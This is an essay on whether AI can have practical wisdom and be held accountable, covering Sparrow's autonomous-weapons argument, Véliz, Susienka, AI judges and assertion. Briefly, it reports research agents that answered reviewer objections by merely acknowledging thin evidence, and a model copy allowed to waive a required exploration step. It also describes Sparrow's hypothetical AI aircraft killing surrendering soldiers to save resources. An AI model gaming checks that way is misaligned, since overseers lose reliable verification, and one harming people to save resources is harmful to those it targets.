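Unpopular Front's *Reason v. Rule* uses Aristotle's distinction between *techne* (technique) and *phronesis* (practical wisdom) to argue that AI can have only technique, because technique works by fixed procedures while practical wisdom needs long experience of particular cases. That was a fair description of programs with hand-written rules. But language models learned mostly from particular cases, and nobody could write down the rules they follow, so if they lack practical wisdom, it must be for some other reason.

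In *What AI Can't Know*, the psychologist M. J. Crockett argues from Buddhist ethics that ethical wisdom is embodied and relational, that people pass it on in each other's company, and that nobody can program compassion. Crockett describes an experience that nobody can have with a chatbot, lying in the grass with the Zen teacher Roshi Joan Halifax a few days before Halifax had heart surgery. Crockett later worried about having been too distracted to make the most of it.

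Crockett is surely right that such an afternoon can teach a person something, but it isn't obvious that the lesson comes from bearing the consequences of a choice. Nothing Crockett did caused Halifax's illness. The afternoon mattered because Crockett loved her and might lose her, which is closer to Haugeland's idea of caring than to the acquisition claim. Some of what people learn from a long friendship is also information, such as what a friend's silence means, and most chatbots have too little contact with any one person to learn that. Crockett also concedes that people are forgetful, rash and subject to fear and desire, and that part of AI's appeal is that it might avoid these failings.

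Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave, generally favours training Claude to have good values and judgement over giving it strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. One reason it gives is that training a model to follow a narrow rule can affect how the model understands itself more broadly. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone raised an emotional subject, even when this wouldn't help, the model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

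The constitution compares relying on Claude's judgement to trusting experienced professionals to use theirs instead of a checklist. One objection is that professionals learned from their own experience, while Claude has only read about other people's. Anthropic is betting that a model can still learn such judgement if its makers explain the reasons behind each value. Researchers could test this by training one model on rules and another on reasons, then giving both of them cases that neither the rules nor the examples covered. Claudius's shop gives some grounds for caution, because its results improved when Anthropic made Claudius follow a procedure. But good shopkeepers also use checklists, and the models that ran the shop were older than the constitution.

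Johnson, Grossmann and colleagues propose a more specific target in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*. Grossmann also found that students reasoned more wisely about other people's relationships than about their own. The group argues that AI most lacks metacognition, the ability to think about one's own thinking. A wise person knows roughly where her knowledge ends, looks for other points of view, and adjusts to the situation. The researchers think engineers could build these habits into machines without giving the machines a stake in the outcome, and that this would make AI more reliable in unfamiliar situations and easier to cooperate with.

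The rejected research papers suggest that recognising a limit is not enough. Reviewers correctly told the agents that their evidence was too thin, and the agents mostly responded by saying so in the paper. They were a little like Damasio's three patients who knew which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. As a simple remedy, engineers could try making an agent drop its approach and start again after a fixed number of rejections. Kirgis and colleagues had tried something similar at an earlier stage by requiring 48 hours of exploration, but they let another copy of the model waive the requirement if it judged that the agent had explored enough.

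## Who answers for a decision: responsibility and judgement

Even if a machine decides well, people may not want it to decide on a prison sentence, a diagnosis or a military strike, because nobody can punish it, shame it or make it repair any harm it causes. The most popular statement of this objection, attributed to a 1979 IBM training session, is that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

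Nobody can now check where the line came from. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the photograph of the page to a tweet from February 2017. The person who posted it later said that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An archivist at IBM searched the company's collection several times and couldn't find the page, although branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, cites only a tweet. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's website, credits an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" without an archive reference. The page may well be genuine, but that wouldn't show that the line was ever company policy.

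The line depends on a further premise, that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it, and not on a claim that computers make bad decisions. Suppose a manager lets a program choose which of a retailer's shops to close. If the program chooses badly, her employer can still sack her, so someone is accountable even though the computer isn't. Because a machine can't answer for its decisions, some people conclude that it has no judgement, others that it has no authority to decide, and others that somebody else must answer for it. An argument for one of these conclusions may not settle the others.

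### A liable owner and an adviser nobody can sue

Suppose the owner of a small bus company skips brake inspections to save money. A court could fine or imprison him after a crash, and everyone in town knows his name. He knows this and sends the buses out anyway. A retired mechanic who lives abroad reads the maintenance records as a favour to one of the drivers and correctly says which two buses have dangerous brakes. She has signed nothing, and no court could make her pay if she were wrong.

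The owner is answerable but has bad judgement, while the mechanic has good judgement but isn't answerable. So a person can have good judgement even if nobody has the power to make them answer for it. The example doesn't show that the mechanic could judge well if she cared about nothing, because she may still care what happens to the passengers.

Only the owner has the authority to withdraw the buses, because the company is his. The passengers would be safer if the mechanic decided, but they might still want the final decision to rest with someone they can sue. That is a reason to care who has authority, even when somebody else knows better.

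### A war crime without a defendant

The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the best-known argument from punishment in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has not mistaken them for anyone else, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial.

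Sparrow first considers the programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. If the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. He thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer who sent the aircraft is a more natural person to blame, since armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. But Sparrow argues that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer would be blamed for a decision she didn't control.

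The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. People could lock it up, damage it or destroy it, but Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. He also thinks the suffering must be real enough that we would feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so armies would lose their main reason for sending it in a soldier's place.

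Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, partly because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. His conclusion is about authority, and he says that even a machine with far more tactical knowledge than any human would fail his test. He compares these weapons to child soldiers. A child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child can't take full responsibility for the killing.

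Sparrow's argument is weakest in its treatment of the officer. She chose to release a weapon that might bomb the prisoners, even if she didn't choose the bombing itself. If she knew the danger was serious, a court could convict her of recklessness without claiming that she controlled the bombing. Sparrow's worry is more persuasive if the weapon had behaved well for ten years and she had good reason to trust it, because then perhaps nobody did anything blameworthy. But he accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, and a weapon that very rarely killed unlawfully might not be one of them.

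Sparrow expects that requiring a human to approve each strike would help only for a while, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link. The human may also already depend on the machine. A pilot who fires at an icon that a computer has labelled hostile makes the final decision but relies on the computer's judgement about who is there.

### Building something to punish

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate and assign as needed. On their view, the law could create an artificial "individual" that signs contracts and faces sanctions if it breaks them.

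*The Responsibility Anchor* (He, 2026) argues that a court that seizes a data centre confiscates a resource but does not sanction the AI system that ran there. For a real sanction, the entity that acted must still exist, have a stake, and be unable to avoid the penalty. The paper argues that the law can create these conditions by degrees. Suppose an AI trading agent had to keep a deposit to go on trading, and a court could take the deposit. The people the agent harmed could then get their money back. But the arrangement wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, since the agent need not suffer, and it wouldn't by itself make the agent trade any better.

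The preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* questions whether anyone could be held to account for a model's ruling, because a company may retrain or replace the model before the appeal is heard. It contrasts this with the conscience a human judge has formed over decades. But human judges also retire or die before appeals, and the higher court can still correct their decisions by examining the record and the reasons. A court could likewise correct a model's decision after the model is replaced, even though replacement makes the decision-maker harder to punish.

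Punishment may be the wrong thing to ask for. A reader commenting on the writer Andy Masley's blog argues that people hold each other accountable only to change or stop bad behaviour, and that training already does this to AI systems without hurting them. This is a good reply to someone who wants to prevent the next bombing, but a weaker one to the relatives of people killed in the first, who may want more than an assurance that engineers have updated the software.

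### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, draws a stronger conclusion than Sparrow does. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms aren't moral agents at all. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would donate to charity or betray a friend, just as people do, without feeling compassion or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are a partial version of this, since they now do some of the same tasks as people but feel nothing. Her argument goes roughly like this:

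1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to her.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.
4. Algorithms cannot feel.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents, and the people who make and use them must answer for what they do.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping. She says the stranger's aching arms are not a *reason* for the robot, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like and no desire to relieve them. It is only following an instruction. She doesn't require people to have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Like Haugeland, she requires a capacity to feel, but she doesn't say that the agent must have something at stake in each decision.

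A moral zombie behaves like a person by definition, so a zombie doctor would send home the same patients as a human doctor. The thought experiment therefore can't show that machines decide badly. Véliz argues separately that they do, because algorithms follow proxies for what is good. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and she will always miss some other exception. Language models don't run on hand-written rules like these, but their makers also use proxies, such as raters' approval. So the problem may remain, but better proxies could reduce it without giving the machine feelings.

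Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency doesn't require feeling, because a being with no experiences could still act, have moral concepts, understand morality and respond to moral reasons. On a popular account, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, and no feeling has to accompany it. For example, a teacher may want a marker so she can write on the whiteboard, without any particular feeling of wanting it. Semler doesn't claim that any existing AI system is a moral agent.

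Pain is a harder case than markers. It seems possible to always use the word "pain" correctly and still not know what is so bad about it. But to decide whether a treatment is worth the pain, a doctor mainly needs to know how much it hurts and how much her patient minds, and he can tell her both. If a machine that weighs these correctly still lacks something, that will not affect its decision.

Véliz also worries that if people call algorithms moral agents, the companies behind them will escape blame. She says locking up a robot would be "mere staging". Her worry is a good reason to keep the companies answerable, but it doesn't show whether algorithms are moral agents. Blame can also fall on more than one party. A hospital may have to compensate a patient for its doctor's negligence, even though the doctor is a moral agent.

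### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that handing decisions to a machine, even one that always got them right, would deprive the people it decides about of "recognition respect", the respect that everyone deserves simply for being a person. Someone sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision from a person who understands what the sentence will do to him and endorses it anyway. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, which a judge who only reads out a program's result doesn't do.

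Susienka distinguishes this from Sparrow's problem, which arises when something has gone wrong and nobody can answer for it. In her cases, nothing has to go wrong. A particular person, such as a judge or a doctor, already has duties to the person whose life is at issue and has passed them on. She thinks passing on these duties also harms the person who does it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on a man may start to question the law, and she could lose that habit if a program did the sentencing. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which.

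This is the best argument for human decisions that doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. It gives a reason not to let a machine decide on a life sentence even if the machine's judgement is excellent. But Susienka's case assumes that the machine and the human experts agree, so it doesn't show who should decide when one of them is better. Suppose a panel of doctors wrongly refuses a life-saving treatment to six patients in every hundred, and a machine wrongly refuses it to two. If the panel decides, all hundred patients get recognition, but four more wrongly go without treatment. Many patients would prefer the machine. Perhaps each patient should be free to give up the right to a human decision, as people can give up a right to a lawyer.

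Susienka also complains that AI judges people as members of statistical groups, but goes too far in saying that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If three quarters of patients with the same symptoms as an old man relapse, a good doctor will treat this as a reason to keep him in hospital. He can fairly ask her to consider whether he differs from the others, but she should begin with what happened to them.

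One compromise is for the machine to recommend and the doctor to decide, but Susienka doubts that doctors would often overrule it. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning that people in this position may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Hospitals could measure the problem by adding wrong recommendations to practice cases and counting how many each doctor catches, since a doctor who catches most of them is still using her own judgement.

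Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers, unlike weapons that armies already accept. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that this contrast is illusory. An artillery crew that shells a distant ridge doesn't consider each man on it either. Susienka can avoid this objection because her argument relies on relationships like that between doctor and patient, and the crew has no such relationship with the men on the ridge.

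### Reasons for a ruling

People can also demand that a judge explain her decision, whether or not they could punish her for it. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi (2024) argues that an AI judge could never meet this demand. He imagines a "syntax monster" that uses patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would have written. If it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, it can only tell him how often certain patterns of letters occur in certain documents. That explains where the ruling came from, but it isn't even an attempt to justify it.

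A social scientist might similarly find that judges give harsher sentences when they haven't had lunch, but no judge could offer that as her reason. Afrouzi concludes that courts shouldn't use AI judges even if they ruled exactly as human judges do. He doesn't object to a newspaper printing the monster's prediction of a book review, because he thinks the rationale behind the text doesn't matter in that case.

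Afrouzi's argument depends on the claim that a system built on correlations can't also respond to reasons. He stipulates this for the monster, but it is less obvious of real systems. A neuroscientist could describe a human judge's ruling as the product of firing neurons, and the judge would still have had her reasons. One partial test would be to change a fact that matters in law, such as whether Tom was an adult when he borrowed the money, and see whether the system changes both its ruling and its stated reason. Neither should change if only Tom's name does. Afrouzi could reply that a system which passed had only found better correlations, but then he would need to say what evidence could show that it was responding to reasons.

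### Whether a machine can assert anything

Some philosophers think that a machine which can't answer for its words isn't telling anyone anything. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two conditions for making an assertion. The speaker's output must have the function of describing how things are, and the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction the speaker. Language models that have had only their initial training on text fail the first condition. Models trained further to be correct may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that they still fail the second. They also consider whether a person can use such a model to make an assertion by proxy, much as a company speaks through its press officer.

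*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that people can't make sense of a conversation with a chatbot unless they treat the chatbot itself as the speaker. It offers a choice between broadening the idea of responsibility to include chatbots and denying that they really speak, and favours the first.

What a speaker commits to by asserting something determines how demanding the second condition is. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares two views. On the view associated with Charles Sanders Peirce, the speaker becomes liable to a penalty if her claim is false. Robert Brandom is associated with the other view, that she takes on a duty to defend her claim if challenged. Shapiro finds this second view more defensible, and a chatbot comes closer to meeting its requirement, since it can give reasons for a claim and withdraw the claim when a user shows that it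 is wrong. Even a penalty need not hurt the speaker. Grimmelmann notes in *The Defamation Machine* that the law already accepts that a corporation, which has no feelings, can commit defamation.

Asserting something is different from judging it, since the mechanic could judge that the brakes were dangerous and tell nobody. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a model's statement that a patient will relapse is more like a thermometer reading than a doctor's word. But people can rely on a good thermometer, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether it can be held responsible for its readings.

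### Standing behind a verdict

A defender of the link between judgement and answerability can reply that the mechanic did more than produce a correct answer, because she told the driver that the brakes were dangerous and was prepared to say why. If she had added that she wouldn't explain and didn't care whether he believed her, he could reasonably have taken her warning for a guess. On this view, judging means standing behind a verdict, which includes being ready to answer for it, and a machine that outputs "dangerous" hasn't done this, however often it is right.

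This view is better than the claim that a judge must face punishment. It explains why people distinguish a considered opinion from a hunch, and it fits Brian Cantwell Smith's demand for commitment to the world. It also allows for the mechanic, who was ready to answer for her opinion although nobody could make her. If she had posted it and died the same night, it would still have been her judgement.

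Juries are a harder test of whether judgement requires answering for a decision, because jurors clearly give verdicts but don't have to answer for them. In 1670, a London jury refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead of unlawful assembly, and the court fined the jurors. One of them, Edward Bushell, went to prison rather than pay, until a higher court freed him. Since then, English judges have not been able to punish jurors for their verdict. Criminal juries in England also don't give reasons, and the person they convict can't demand an explanation.

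The defender can answer that jurors explain themselves to each other in the jury room, and that a conscientious juror could explain her vote. Both are usually true, but a juror who listened carefully, said nothing and would hate to explain her vote has still judged the case. If the defender says that she is answerable to her own conscience, he has returned to the idea that a judge must care about getting it right, which someone can do without being answerable to other people.

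Anonymous reviewers of scientific papers are a little more answerable. The authors can't find out who rejected their work, but the editor knows who the reviewers are and can stop using a careless one. In a randomised trial at the *British Medical Journal*, reported in 1999, van Rooyen and colleagues asked some reviewers to let the authors know their names. This made no significant difference to the quality of the reviews, though more of those reviewers declined the job. Reviewers seem to judge about as well when the people they judge can't confront them, although everyone in the trial still had an editor to satisfy.

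Juries also show how a legal system can give authority to people who don't answer for their verdicts, by having others answer in their place. A higher court can overturn a conviction, and the state may compensate someone who went to prison for a crime he didn't commit. A legislature could make similar arrangements for a machine's decisions, with a human court to correct them and a company or the state to pay for the harm. But jurors are also the defendant's fellow citizens, who sit in the same room and look at him while they listen. If Susienka is right that a defendant deserves this kind of recognition, appeals and compensation could not provide it when a machine decides the case.
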